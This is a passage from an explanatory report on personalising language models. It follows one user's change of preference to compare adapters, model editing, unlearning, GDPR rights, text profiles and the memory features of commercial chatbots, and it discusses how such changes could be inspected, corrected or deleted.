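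Strengthening these heads had mixed effects. In a test with 100 news headlines, people judged that this method's headline matched the user's profile better 40% of the time, and that a competing method's did 34% of the time. On all three models tested, the scholarly titles it produced had less word overlap with the authors' own titles than those from any of the three competing methods.

### Who could carry out an inspection?

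Most of these methods need access that an ordinary user doesn't have.

| Inspection | What it needs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A conversation | Ruth, but the answer is unreliable |
| Comparing answers with and without personalisation | A switch in the product | Ruth |
| Describing her choices in words | A copy of her preference pairs | Ruth, with the help of any good chatbot |
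| Calculating which matched answers the adapter favours | Probabilities with the adapter on and off | The provider or an auditor |
| Training a reporting adapter | The base model and, usually, many other adapters | The provider or a well-funded auditor |
| Examining activations or attention heads | The model's internal calculations | The provider or an auditor |

Keeping the adapter on her own device would only partly help Ruth. She could give the file to an auditor of her choice, but the auditor couldn't do much with it without the base model. If anyone can download the base model, an independent expert could carry out every inspection in the table. That expert would also learn a good deal about Ruth, especially from her preference pairs.

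A provider could do much of this work for Ruth without showing her any weights. It could let her download her pairs, let her turn personalisation off, and run a standard set of matched tests on her adapter. It could then report the results in a few sentences, such as "Your answers are about half as long as the default, and blunter. They include sources as often as the default." Ruth would see that the model is still tuned for bluntness and has not learned that she wants sources.

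## Can a person correct or delete what was learned?

Suppose those matched tests show that Ruth's adapter still favours bluntness. She wants to remove that preference and keep the short, sourced answers. The developer has four options, but none does exactly what she wants.

| Option | Cost | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Add gentler choices | Ruth's time and another round of training | The old choices, which still count |
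| Retrain without the old choices | Minutes of computing | Little evidence that she likes short, sourced answers |
| Edit the weights | Seconds of computing | The earlier training, underneath the edit |
| Delete the adapter | Almost nothing | Whatever her data taught any shared weights |

### Adding new choices

New choices have to override what the model learned from old ones. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how well several methods handle this, using synthetic users who each liked or disliked four film genres. A first batch of ratings included two films per genre. A second batch reversed some of the user's opinions, confirmed others and left the rest out. The model then had to predict whether the user would like films in neither batch. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

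| Opinion in the second batch | No personal information | Full history in the prompt | Private adapter retrained on everything | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 51 | 60 | 78 | 100 |
| Reversed | 51 | 50 | 51 | 100 |
| Not mentioned | 51 | 55 | 65 | 99.7 |

The retrained adapter did no better than guessing on reversed opinions. We should expect this, because its training data contained two old ratings and two new ones that contradicted them, and ordinary retraining gives newer ratings no extra weight.

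Putting the full history in the prompt didn't help either, so information stored as text isn't necessarily easy to correct. But the history was a raw list of ratings, including contradictory ones, rather than an updated profile. The 7-billion-weight model also made little use of the history when opinions hadn't changed.

WASP is a hypernetwork that keeps an 8.7 MB summary of each user. It reads only the new items, updates the summary and outputs a new adapter. With 20,000 tokens of history, retraining a private adapter took more than 100 times as much computation as a WASP update. But WASP's near-perfect score came after training on 96,000 histories of this kind. It shows that a system can learn to overwrite a clearly stated opinion, but Ruth's change of mind about tone would be harder to detect.

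A running summary also makes complete removal harder. Each version builds on the last, so to remove one old choice, the developer would have to go back to the summary made before that choice and redo every later update without it. The adapters that Kim and Kim update have the same problem, because each update starts from the previous adapter.

Another approach is to give older choices less weight, as described earlier. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that standard DPO treats a change of mind as noise. Their version multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a discount:

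weight of a pair = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present, t is the time of the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each of Ruth's choices takes one time step. With γ at 0.98, the 2% discount used earlier, her 200 blunt choices outweigh her 20 gentle ones by about two to one. With γ at 0.95, the gentle choices outweigh the blunt ones by 12.8 to 7.2, but her whole history counts for no more than about 39 pairs. The discount applies to the whole pair, so the evidence that she likes short answers fades as quickly as the evidence about bluntness. In experiments, the method beat ordinary DPO on simulated changes of preference and matched it when preferences stayed the same.

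*RAIE* (2026), a method for recommendation systems, divides a person's history into regions, gives each region its own adapter, and retrains only the adapter for the region where preferences have shifted. That could suit someone who has stopped liking horror films. Ruth's preference about tone affects answers on every subject, so it probably wouldn't fall within a single region.

### Retraining without the old choices

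If Ruth's adapter learned only from her own pairs, the developer can discard the 200 old ones and train a new adapter from the base model. The new adapter will contain nothing learned from the discarded pairs. Retraining takes a few minutes at most, but discarding the pairs also removes most of the evidence that she likes short answers with sources.

As a compromise, a language model could rewrite the old answers so that both answers in each pair are equally gentle. They would still differ in length and sourcing, and the new adapter could learn from those differences without learning anything about tone. This assumes that Ruth would have made the same choices between the rewritten answers. If she had picked a short answer mainly because it was blunt, the rewritten pair would wrongly count as evidence that she prefers short answers.

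### Editing one preference

Model editing changes a specific association in a model's weights and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Researchers developed it mainly to correct facts. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses it to store preferences and calls this Personalization Editing.

Each preference has a subject and a target, such as "hobby" and "cycling". An editing algorithm adjusts the model's weights until it answers "What's my hobby?" with "cycling". To make the edit work with other wordings, the method uses up to nine related terms for each subject and target, such as "pastime" and "biking", though three terms gave most of the benefit.

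To test the method, the researchers built User Preference Question Answering (UPQA), a data set of over 1,000 preferences from synthetic personas. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four questions for each preference: a direct one, a rewording, a request for a product recommendation, and an indirect question such as "What should I do this weekend?"

Edited models recalled the preferences more reliably than models given them in the prompt. ROME, a well-known editing algorithm, did well on direct questions but failed on the other kinds of question. A restricted form of fine-tuning, which trains only on the target answer, worked better on varied questions. It was also the fastest method, at 0.2 seconds per preference, compared with 2 seconds for ROME and 13.6 seconds for LoRA. Huang and colleagues count this restricted fine-tuning as an editing method, so their claim that editing beats fine-tuning applies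 only to some kinds of fine-tuning.

They also tested whether a preference survives ten turns of unrelated conversation. Edited models kept taking it into account, while prompted models did so less than 20% of the time by the eighth turn. This is evidence against supplying preferences as text in the prompt, but the prompted version put the preference before all the unrelated conversation. A product could instead repeat the profile next to each new question. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

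The edits did little harm to the model's other abilities. Llama 3 8B scored 62.0% on a test of school mathematics before editing and between 61.4% and 62.1% afterwards.

These experiments added preferences and didn't test reversing or removing them. The method is also a poor fit for Ruth's request, because tone depends on word choices throughout every answer. A developer could edit the model to answer "gentle" when she asks what tone she prefers, but the model might still write bluntly.

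### Giving each fact an address

A developer can change a fact in a model without retraining if they know where the model stores it. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) does this with a model that has a large lookup table added to two of its layers. As the model reads, software converts the last few tokens into addresses in the table, and the model adds the rows at those addresses to its calculation.

To record that a user's doctor is called Patel, the method finds the roughly 16 rows that the model uses for the phrase "My doctor's name is Dr." It then adjusts only those rows until the model continues the phrase with "Patel". The model uses other rows for text without that phrase, so it processes that text exactly as before.

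Li compared these memory rows with private adapters by using each to store facts about 20 synthetic users in the same model of 1.22 billion weights. Li ran the experiment three times with different random starting points, and each time measured how much worse the model became at predicting unrelated web text. The unmodified model scored about 0.73 bits per byte on this measure, where lower is better.

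| | Private adapter | Memory rows |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss on unrelated text, bits per byte | 1.70 | 0.00005 |
| Storage for one person with 100 facts | 14.2 MB | 88 KB |
| Storage for a million such people | 14.2 TB | 88 GB |

The adapters more than tripled the loss, but this was a severe test. They had rank 64, eight times that of the OPPU adapters described earlier, and the model was small and had not been trained to follow instructions. The edits by Huang and colleagues, some of which used LoRA, hardly affected larger models that had been trained to do so.

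Li also trained adapters for four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and found much less harm. The test used indirect questions, which require the model to reason from a stored fact. Adapters made the answers worse for 0% to 20% of users, compared with 85% on the small base model. On average, they improved accuracy by 9 to 22 percentage points. The test didn't measure how the adapters affected unrelated text, so they may still have caused some damage there.

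Memory rows store facts but don't help a model combine them. Li stored pairs of facts such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the doctor works. The model answered 91% of questions correctly when their wording matched the phrase in the second fact, but 13% when it had to connect the two facts itself.

Li therefore added one shared adapter, trained on ten other users to reason from facts. The shared adapter and memory rows together answered 41% of indirect questions, compared with 7% for private adapters. Both approaches recalled facts almost perfectly when asked directly. The shared adapter raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.39, and the memory rows did not measurably raise it further.

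The rows also depend heavily on wording. In a small test with four facts, a fact stored under one phrase came up for only half the wordings tried. Storing it under all five wordings solved the problem. Recall also falls as facts accumulate. In a smaller version of the model, the right answer came first 68% of the time with 100 facts and 35% with 1,000.

With only a user's own 34 facts to search, a larger model using text retrieval answered more indirect questions than the combined system. The larger model fell behind when Li added other people's facts to bring the total to 100. A service that searches only Ruth's records wouldn't have that problem, though she might eventually have hundreds of facts of her own.

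Li didn't test deletion, but deleting everything learned about a person should be simple. The server writes a user's rows into the table for each request and restores the original rows afterwards, so discarding the user's rows leaves the model as it was. Removing a single fact could also alter others, because the method adjusts all of a person's rows together and several facts can share a row.

This design suits facts better than preferences. A fact such as a doctor's name has a natural phrase that leads to it, but a preference for gentle answers should affect everything the model writes, so a developer couldn't remove it by clearing a small set of rows.

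### Deleting a private adapter

Deleting an adapter removes everything it learned, provided that no copies remain. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system designed around this fact. All users share the base model and four adapters for subjects such as coding, and no personal data ever enters these shared parts. Everything personal is stored in a separate folder of 2 to 5 MB for each user, which contains a small adapter trained with DPO, a set of adjustments to the model's internal state, and a record of which subjects the person prefers.

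To check that deletion works, Schneider and colleagues switched off the personal folder and compared the model's output with that of a model that had never been personalised. The outputs matched closely enough in 82% of checks on one model and 89% on another. The researchers attribute the remaining mismatches to the randomness of generated text, which is plausible because the pass rates depend strongly on how much random variation the check allows. The rates rose to 97% and 99% with a looser threshold and fell to 24% and 17% with a stricter one.

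A more basic limitation is that the check couldn't detect personal information that had leaked into the shared weights, because both sides of the comparison use them. The guarantee comes from keeping personal data out of the shared weights, so a company can't add it after training them on users' data.

Deleting Ruth's adapter would also remove more than she wants, because it would erase what the adapter learned about her taste for short, sourced answers as well as blunt ones. Her preference pairs and any backups would still exist unless the company deleted them too.

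### What remains in shared weights

Many of the methods that save data or computing do so by training on everyone's data together. In Personalized RLHF, for example, deleting Ruth's ten numbers stops the system from personalising its answers to her but doesn't undo the changes her pairs made to the shared weights. The same is true of PReF's shared functions, and of a hypernetwork if her data helped to train it.

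One person's effect on a large shared model is usually tiny, so nobody is likely to notice Ruth's old taste for bluntness in it. Private details are a greater concern, because models can memorise text they have seen in only a few examples. The certain way to remove her data is to retrain the shared model without it. A company can make this cheaper by splitting its data among several separately trained models and retraining only the one that used hers. But it must set this up before training, and each model then learns from fewer people.

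Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that current methods often hide information instead of erasing it. They trained two models to memorise invented details of 400 people, such as postcodes and blood types, then tried five methods of removing some of those details.

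Under ordinary questioning, much of the information seemed to be gone. With access to the models' internal probabilities, the researchers recovered a large part of it, including up to 97% of the postcodes after one deletion method. They recovered nothing from a model retrained without those details. The exact percentage is uncertain because the postcode tests covered only five people at a time, but the researchers also recovered other kinds of information and saw similar results on both models.

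Removed knowledge can also come back when a model is trained further. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this happens because most unlearning methods alter the strongest patterns in a model's internal state, and further training easily reverses those changes. The paper's method targets weaker patterns and resists relearning better. Personalised models are especially exposed if they keep training on new choices, because the new data may resemble what the developer tried to remove.

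How much a hidden trace matters depends on what it is. If Ruth's model has stopped writing bluntly, a leftover tendency to do so does her no harm unless later training revives it. But if one of her questions contained a source's home address, she would want no trace of the address left in the model.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their data, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, for example when they withdraw the consent a company relied on. Article 20 lets them move data they gave one company to another service, if the first company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

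It is settled that these rights can apply to records such as Ruth's preference pairs and a profile stored under her name. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) compares the information an AI application saves about its users to a conventional database, and points out that Article 5 also requires this information to be accurate and up to date. In the paper's example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. Ruth's questions on behalf of her colleagues could mislead a system in the same way.

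The GDPR doesn't mention model weights, so how it applies to an adapter is more open to argument. There is a strong case that Ruth's adapter is personal data, because the company made it from her choices, links it to her account and uses it to treat her differently from other people. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that whether coded data counts as personal can depend on whether the party holding it can identify the person. The European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR that November. Neither would help a company that loads Ruth's adapter whenever she logs in, because the company knows whose it is.

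Even if the adapter is personal data, each right raises its own difficulty:

- **Access:** A file of 4 million unlabelled numbers would tell Ruth nothing. In February 2025, in a case about automated credit checks, the Court of Justice ruled that a complex formula isn't an adequate explanation of such a decision. That ruling concerns decisions with serious consequences, so it probably doesn't cover the tone of a chatbot, but the same reasoning would support giving Ruth a summary in words.
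- **Correction:** Her old pairs are accurate records of what she chose at the time. The outdated part is the conclusion that she still likes bluntness, and it has no separate entry in the adapter that the company could correct.
- **Portability:** European regulators' guidance says that this right covers data observed from a person's behaviour, but not what a company infers from it. Ruth could therefore take her choices to another service, but probably not her adapter.

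For shared weights, the main guidance is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. It says a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and regulators must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain that data by asking the model questions. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the training data or even the model.

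The opinion guides regulators but doesn't settle the law as a court judgment would. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models don't store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The privacy group noyb disagreed in a complaint to Norway's regulator in March 2025, after ChatGPT falsely said a man had murdered his children. It argued that blocking the false statement isn't enough if the model still contains it.

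The results from Hu and colleagues matter for this dispute because a company could show a regulator that its model no longer reveals someone's details in conversation, even though an auditor with access to the weights could still recover them.

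## How do written profiles, rules and preference graphs personalise a model?

A company can avoid the difficulty of correcting weights by storing what it has learned about Ruth as text and adding the relevant parts to her prompt. A complete system of this kind runs through a loop:

1. Gather evidence, such as Ruth's instructions, her choices between answers, or her changes to a draft.
2. Write down a preference in readable form.
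3. Show it to her.
4. Let her correct or delete it.
5. When she asks something, select the preferences that matter for that question.
6. Give them to the model along with the question.

Researchers have mostly studied the steps that software can do alone. Of the experiments in this section, only one small pilot let people write the entries themselves, and none measured what happened when someone corrected an inferred profile.

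### Rules that the person writes

The simplest evidence of what a person wants is a written instruction. Ruth writes "Keep answers short. Be blunt. Cite sources", and the product adds those words to each prompt. The system needs no examples and has nothing to infer. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives sample instructions such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes."

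But Ruth might never think to write "Use fewer adjectives", even if she always picks the answer with fewer. The other methods try to find such preferences for her.

### Profiles inferred from choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a method that writes a short profile of a person, usually from 5 to 15 preference pairs. A language model looks at each pair without knowing anything about the person, guesses which answer they chose, and explains why. Software discards the explanations behind wrong guesses. The method repeats this ten times with different subsets of the pairs and keeps the explanations that best help the model predict a few choices it had set aside. The model turns those explanations into the profile. It then goes through the pairs again with the profile in its prompt, and the software keeps the most useful pairs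 as examples.

Checking explanations against choices that were set aside should remove some that sound right but are wrong. With so few pairs, though, wrong explanations can pass by luck. If only three choices are left for checking, a set of explanations that predicts no better than guessing has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. With ten such sets, there is a 74% chance that at least one will.

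The researchers tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 PRISM participants. They kept only pairs of responses on which several AI judges disagreed, which made people's choices hard to predict. The table shows the percentage of choices that Llama 3.3 70B predicted correctly with different information in its prompt, alongside the result for a pooled reward model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
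|---|---|---|
| Llama, no personal information | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama, profile only | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Llama, example choices only | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Llama, profile and example choices | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Pooled reward model | 71.5 | 63.5 |

With this model, all of the gain came from the example choices rather than the profile. But with the 8-billion-weight Llama, a profile written using instructions developed on the larger model raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 59.2% without any examples. The pooled reward model, trained on thousands of other people's choices and given no information about the individual, still beat every prompt by a wide margin. Adding the profile to it made no clear difference.

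It matters for Ruth that the examples did the work, because she can read an example but can't edit the bluntness out of it.

More choices help. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra pair between 2 and 15, and five pairs were enough to beat the unpersonalised version. The profiles also contain some information about the individual. PRISM participants had written what they wanted from an AI model, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each profile strongly matched such a statement. By this measure, 56% of profiles matched the person's own statement and about 47% matched a stranger's, so much of what the profiles contained would have suited other people too.

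SynthesizeMe relies on a model's existing ability to write profiles. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train that ability directly. Their method, PLUS, has one model that summarises a person's history and a reward model that reads the summary before scoring answers. The summariser earns:

reward for a summary = log σ(r(chosen, given the summary) − r(rejected, given the summary))

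This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the summary as an extra input. Suppose a summary of Ruth's history records only that she asked about vitamin C, and the reward model gives her actual choice a 50% chance. The summary gets a reward of −0.69. If a summary that mentions short, sourced answers raises the chance to 80%, it gets a reward of −0.22, so training makes summaries like it more likely. Training alternates between the summariser and the reward model.

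In a simple test with artificial users who liked either cats or dogs, the trained summariser wrote that a user wanted to hear about cats, while an untrained one sometimes wrote that the user preferred short, factual information. After training only on these users, PLUS predicted 94% of the choices of users who preferred birds or rabbits, compared with 86% for an untrained summariser and 73% for a reward model that read the past choices directly.

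On a harder test, simulated users valued either helpfulness or honesty. PLUS predicted 69% of their choices, compared with 58% for a pooled model and 59% when GPT-4o wrote the summaries without this training. PLUS also reached 68% from ordinary conversations with no preference pairs, which is useful because most people never supply them.

Real people were again much harder to predict. After five conversations with each of 1,000 PRISM participants, PLUS predicted 62.9% of their choices in a sixth conversation, compared with 59.8% for the pooled model. PLUS did poorly on people outside the training data. A summary is rewarded for helping the reward model predict choices, whether or not it is true of the person, so Ruth would still need to check hers.

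### Preferences inferred from edits

Ruth also reveals her preferences when she corrects a draft. If she changes "This date is wrong" to "The sources don't support this date", the system can infer that she objected to the tone, because the length and the conclusion hardly changed. A choice between two complete answers rarely isolates one trait this clearly.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of learning PRELUDE and introduces an algorithm for it called CIPHER. For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones and retrieves the preferences it recorded for them. A language model merges these into one description and uses it to write a draft. If the person changes very little, CIPHER records the same description for the new document. If they change a lot, the model compares the draft with the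 edited version and writes a new description that would explain the edits. CIPHER adds at most three model calls to each request.

In the main test, GPT-4 simulated a user for 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails from notes. The user wanted a different style for each kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and questions and answers for film reviews. The system had to infer these differences. The table shows how many tokens the user had to add, delete or replace in total.

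| What the system used | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with preferences from five similar documents | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails. With a different measure of document similarity, it reduced editing for emails by 73%. But the user still edited about five times as much as when the system had the true preference.

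Applying one preference to every document made the summaries worse than learning no preferences. Each preference needs a scope, because an accurate description of what someone wants in one kind of document can be wrong for another.

CIPHER's descriptions were often imperfect. For summaries, 48% were closest to the correct preference out of five, compared with 20% by chance. Near the end of one run, CIPHER recorded that the user wanted "whimsical clarity" in summaries of film reviews, when the user's true preference was for direct, concise questions and answers. A real user could have deleted "whimsical" after the first odd summary.

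The checks with people were very small. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits. Three other people edited summaries to fit a preference that the researchers assigned. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written from the assigned preference itself. Neither check measured how well the method learns a person's own taste.

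### Preferences stored as a graph

A knowledge graph stores information as triples that link two things, such as (dog, enjoys, meat). *Knowledge Graph Tuning* (Sun, Du and Chen, 2024) personalises a model by changing the triples it can retrieve. In the paper's example, someone with a vegetarian dog replaces that triple with (dog, enjoys, vegetables), and the model then recommends vegetarian dog food.

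The chance of a given answer depends on which fact the model retrieves and on what it does with that fact:

P(answer) = sum over all facts of P(retrieving the fact) × P(answer, given the fact)

Suppose the graph contains both a vegetable triple and a meat triple, and the model is equally likely to retrieve either. If it recommends vegetarian food 90% of the time after retrieving the vegetable triple and 10% of the time after retrieving the meat triple, it recommends vegetarian food 50% of the time overall. Removing the meat triple raises this to 90%.

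When a user corrects an answer, the language model proposes five possible relations between the subject of the question and the correct answer. Each subject, relation and answer form a triple, and the software calculates how likely the model is to give the correct answer with each one. It adds the most helpful triple, removes the least helpful existing one, and repeats this, without changing the model's weights, until the model gives the user's answer with enough confidence.

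The researchers tested this with answers that contradict real facts, giving one correction for each. Llama 3 8B then favoured the user's answer over its original one for 95% of questions, and for 87% when the questions were reworded. None of the five methods that changed weights exceeded 55% on either test, and their performance fell sharply as corrections accumulated. The graph method took 0.15 seconds per correction and used less than half as much GPU memory as any of the weight-changing methods.

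These were isolated facts, each with a clearly labelled subject and answer. A preference for gentle answers has no such subject, because it applies whatever the question is about. In the vegetarian example, the graph's new triple covers all dogs, so the model might wrongly recommend vegetarian food for a neighbour's dog too.

### Choice Vectors: a readable graph with hidden steering

A preference graph can record a person's style preferences in words while another mechanism applies them. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines three components. First, a person picks one statement from each of about ten pairs. One pair, for example, contrasts accepting sarcasm almost anywhere with preferring sincere, empathetic language. Second, software steers the model's activations using a few texts the person likes and a few they dislike. It averages the activations for each group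 and subtracts the disliked average from the liked one. Adding the result, called a difference vector, to the activations during later answers pushes the style towards the texts the person liked. Third, a graph records preferences in words, with the contexts in which they apply, and each entry can point to a difference vector.

Ruth could read the statements she chose and the entries in the graph, but not the vectors. If she changed an entry from "blunt" to "gentle", the software would also have to replace the vector behind it, or the model would keep following the old preference.

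In a pilot with 20 people, most finished the choices within three minutes. Between 70% and 85% of participants thought the difference vector brought the text closer to the style they had asked for. The pilot used GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, both very old. Only a handful of experienced users tried the graph. They liked seeing how the system weighed their preferences, but building the graph took too long for casual use, and the pilot produced no figures on how well the graph worked. The paper also rates its approach as easier to interpret and adapt than RLHF and DPO, but these ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

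The team's experience with earlier versions may be more useful than the pilot's percentages. Few people completed a long survey about their preferences, and about 20% abandoned an interview with a chatbot after a few exchanges. Roughly 80% of requests to rewrite an answer were about formality or length, so a short record might cover much of what people want. Watson and colleagues concluded that plain text descriptions were still the most reliable way to give preferences to a language model.

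### Ruth's record

A plain sentence such as "Be blunt" doesn't show where it came from or when it applies. A structured record can store this with each preference. Before her change of mind, Ruth's might look like this:

| Preference | Scope | Source | Date | Confidence | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answers short | All answers | Inferred from 200 choices | 3 March | High | When she asks for detail |
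| Be blunt | All answers | Inferred from 200 choices | 3 March | High | None |
| Cite sources | Factual claims | Written by Ruth | 10 January | Confirmed | Facts she supplied herself |

The software uses the scope and exception to determine when an entry applies. The source shows Ruth whether she stated a preference or the system guessed it. The confidence level helps determine whether the software applies a guess or asks her first. The prompt needs to include only the preferences that apply to the current question, so the extra fields don't have to make it longer.

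In September, Ruth replaces the second entry:

| Preference | Scope | Source | Date | Confidence | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a gentle tone | All answers | Written by Ruth | 14 September | Confirmed | None |

Her next prompt contains "Keep answers short. Use a gentle tone. Cite sources." She doesn't need to judge any new pairs, and the other two entries stay as they were.

The software must also avoid undoing Ruth's edit. Her 200 old choices still suggest that she likes bluntness, so a program that rebuilt the record from them would put the old entry back. To prevent this, an entry that Ruth wrote outranks one that the system inferred, and choices made before her edit can't change the entry she edited. Those choices can still count as evidence that she likes short answers.

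If Ruth still wanted blunt answers for herself, she could keep the old entry and add an exception for answers she plans to forward. The software would then have to recognise those answers, or she would have to point them out.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

Commercial products have parts of this loop, but they store information about a person in several places. A saved note is a separate entry that the user can read and delete. A background summary is compiled from many conversations and continually revised by the system, and the user may see only part of it. A search of past chats retrieves old messages when they seem relevant, but may not record a conclusion about the person.

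ChatGPT uses all three. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on saved memories, past chats, the user's written instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. The improved memory continually updates a broad summary, while the older version keeps a more explicit list. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that selects useful information from a user's history.

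ChatGPT users can read a memory summary and type corrections into it, but the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use. An answer may also list its sources, such as a past chat that contributed to it, though that list can be incomplete too.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude can search earlier conversations when a user asks, while a separate memory carries context into new ones. Users can review and edit what the memory contains. They can also tell Claude to remember something, which updates the memory immediately, according to Syracuse University's guidance for staff and students. Memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude saves sensitive topics only if the user turns on a setting, and it shows a notice each time it does.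 It never stores some kinds of information, including government identity numbers and immigration status.

In Gemini, users can add, view, edit and delete saved notes. Gemini can also refer to past chats and use connected services such as Google Photos and YouTube. Users can review and delete their earlier prompts on a separate activity page.

These differences affect how easily Ruth could remove her old preference. If "Be blunt" is a saved note, she can delete it in any of the three products. If the system inferred it from her conversations, deleting one note may not be enough. To remove a remembered detail from ChatGPT completely, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first shared it, and any other copies. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to a detail less often but doesn't delete the source. That option suits a painful subject better than a tone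 of voice. To change the tone, she would do better to type a correction.

To remove a detail that Gemini has picked up from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. If Ruth used the same approach to remove bluntness, she would also delete the conversations that show she likes short, sourced answers.

A text record can also affect a model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

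### The case for text

Text has its clearest advantage when a person has supplied little data. Ruth can write a rule without judging any pairs, and a correction takes effect from her next question. A model may follow the new rule badly, but she can at least see that the old one has gone. In PRISM-X, written profiles did little to raise people's ratings.

She can also take a text record to another model, which isn't possible with an adapter. SynthesizeMe tested this by having one model write the personal prompts and another use them. Prompts written by a Llama model with only 3 billion weights helped GPT-4o-mini predict people's choices. In separate tests on seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, personal prompts improved accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons, mostly by less than 3 percentage points. Both exceptions were newer Gemini models on Chatbot Arena.

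Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o, whose weights they couldn't change, PLUS summaries of 308 PRISM participants who weren't in the training data. Responses written with a summary beat GPT-4o's default responses 72% of the time. The judge was a reward model that was given the participants' survey answers, so the result shows that the responses fitted people's stated preferences, not that people liked them better.

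Companies have begun to support such moves. Anthropic recommends that users bringing memories to Claude ask their old service to write out what it has stored about them. OpenAI's instructions don't include an export button for memories, but users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers and copy the reply. Either way, the old model writes the summary, and it may leave something out or mix its guesses with things the user said. If Ruth could export the structured record instead, it would show the new service that she had asked for a gentle tone herself, and when.

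## How much control does an editable profile give?

Ruth can read every word of her profile: "Keep answers short. Use a gentle tone. Cite sources." The wording alone doesn't show how gentle the next answer will be or whether it will still be short, so someone has to test the model to find out.

### The edit test

To test an edit, the tester changes one entry, keeps the model, the questions and the rest of the profile the same, and compares the answers before and after. The edit passes if the intended behaviour changes wherever the entry applies and no other behaviour changes. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester also runs the old profile twice and counts only changes larger than the difference between those two runs.

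Suppose Ruth replaces "Be blunt" with "Use a gentle tone", and a test on 200 questions gives these invented results:

| Measure | Old profile, first run | Old profile, second run | New profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt answers | 82% | 80% | 24% |
| Typical length | 61 words | 60 words | 88 words |
| Answers with sources | 91% | 92% | 90% |

The edit changed the tone of most answers and didn't noticeably affect sourcing, but it made answers almost 50% longer. Gentle phrasing takes more words, so Ruth may have to accept some of that increase or set a word limit.

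Detecting the intended change takes far fewer questions than showing that nothing else changed. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference in sourcing is about 6 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,700. Some questions should cover topics where the profile ought to make no difference. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses school mathematics and general knowledge for this purpose. It also tests for narrowing, where a profile leads a model to leave out useful alternatives.

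After a deletion, the answers should match those from an account that never contained the entry. A product can fail this version of the test if a copy survives in another store. ChatGPT, for example, may still draw on the chat in which Ruth first asked for bluntness. *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) describes MidBrain, a commercial memory system that adds a consolidated memory to most prompts and also retrieves past episodes in their original form. If Ruth corrected the consolidated memory, an old episode could still bring back "Be blunt". The tester therefore has to run the whole product with every store switched on.

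None of the following benchmarks runs exactly this test, but each measures part of it.

### Following a stated preference

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark that puts a long, unrelated conversation between a user's preference and a question it affects. For example, a user might mention disliking jazz and much later ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference.

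The table shows how often three models followed the preference when recommending restaurants to travellers. The reminder was a sentence asking the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | After 10 turns | With reminder | After 300 turns | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
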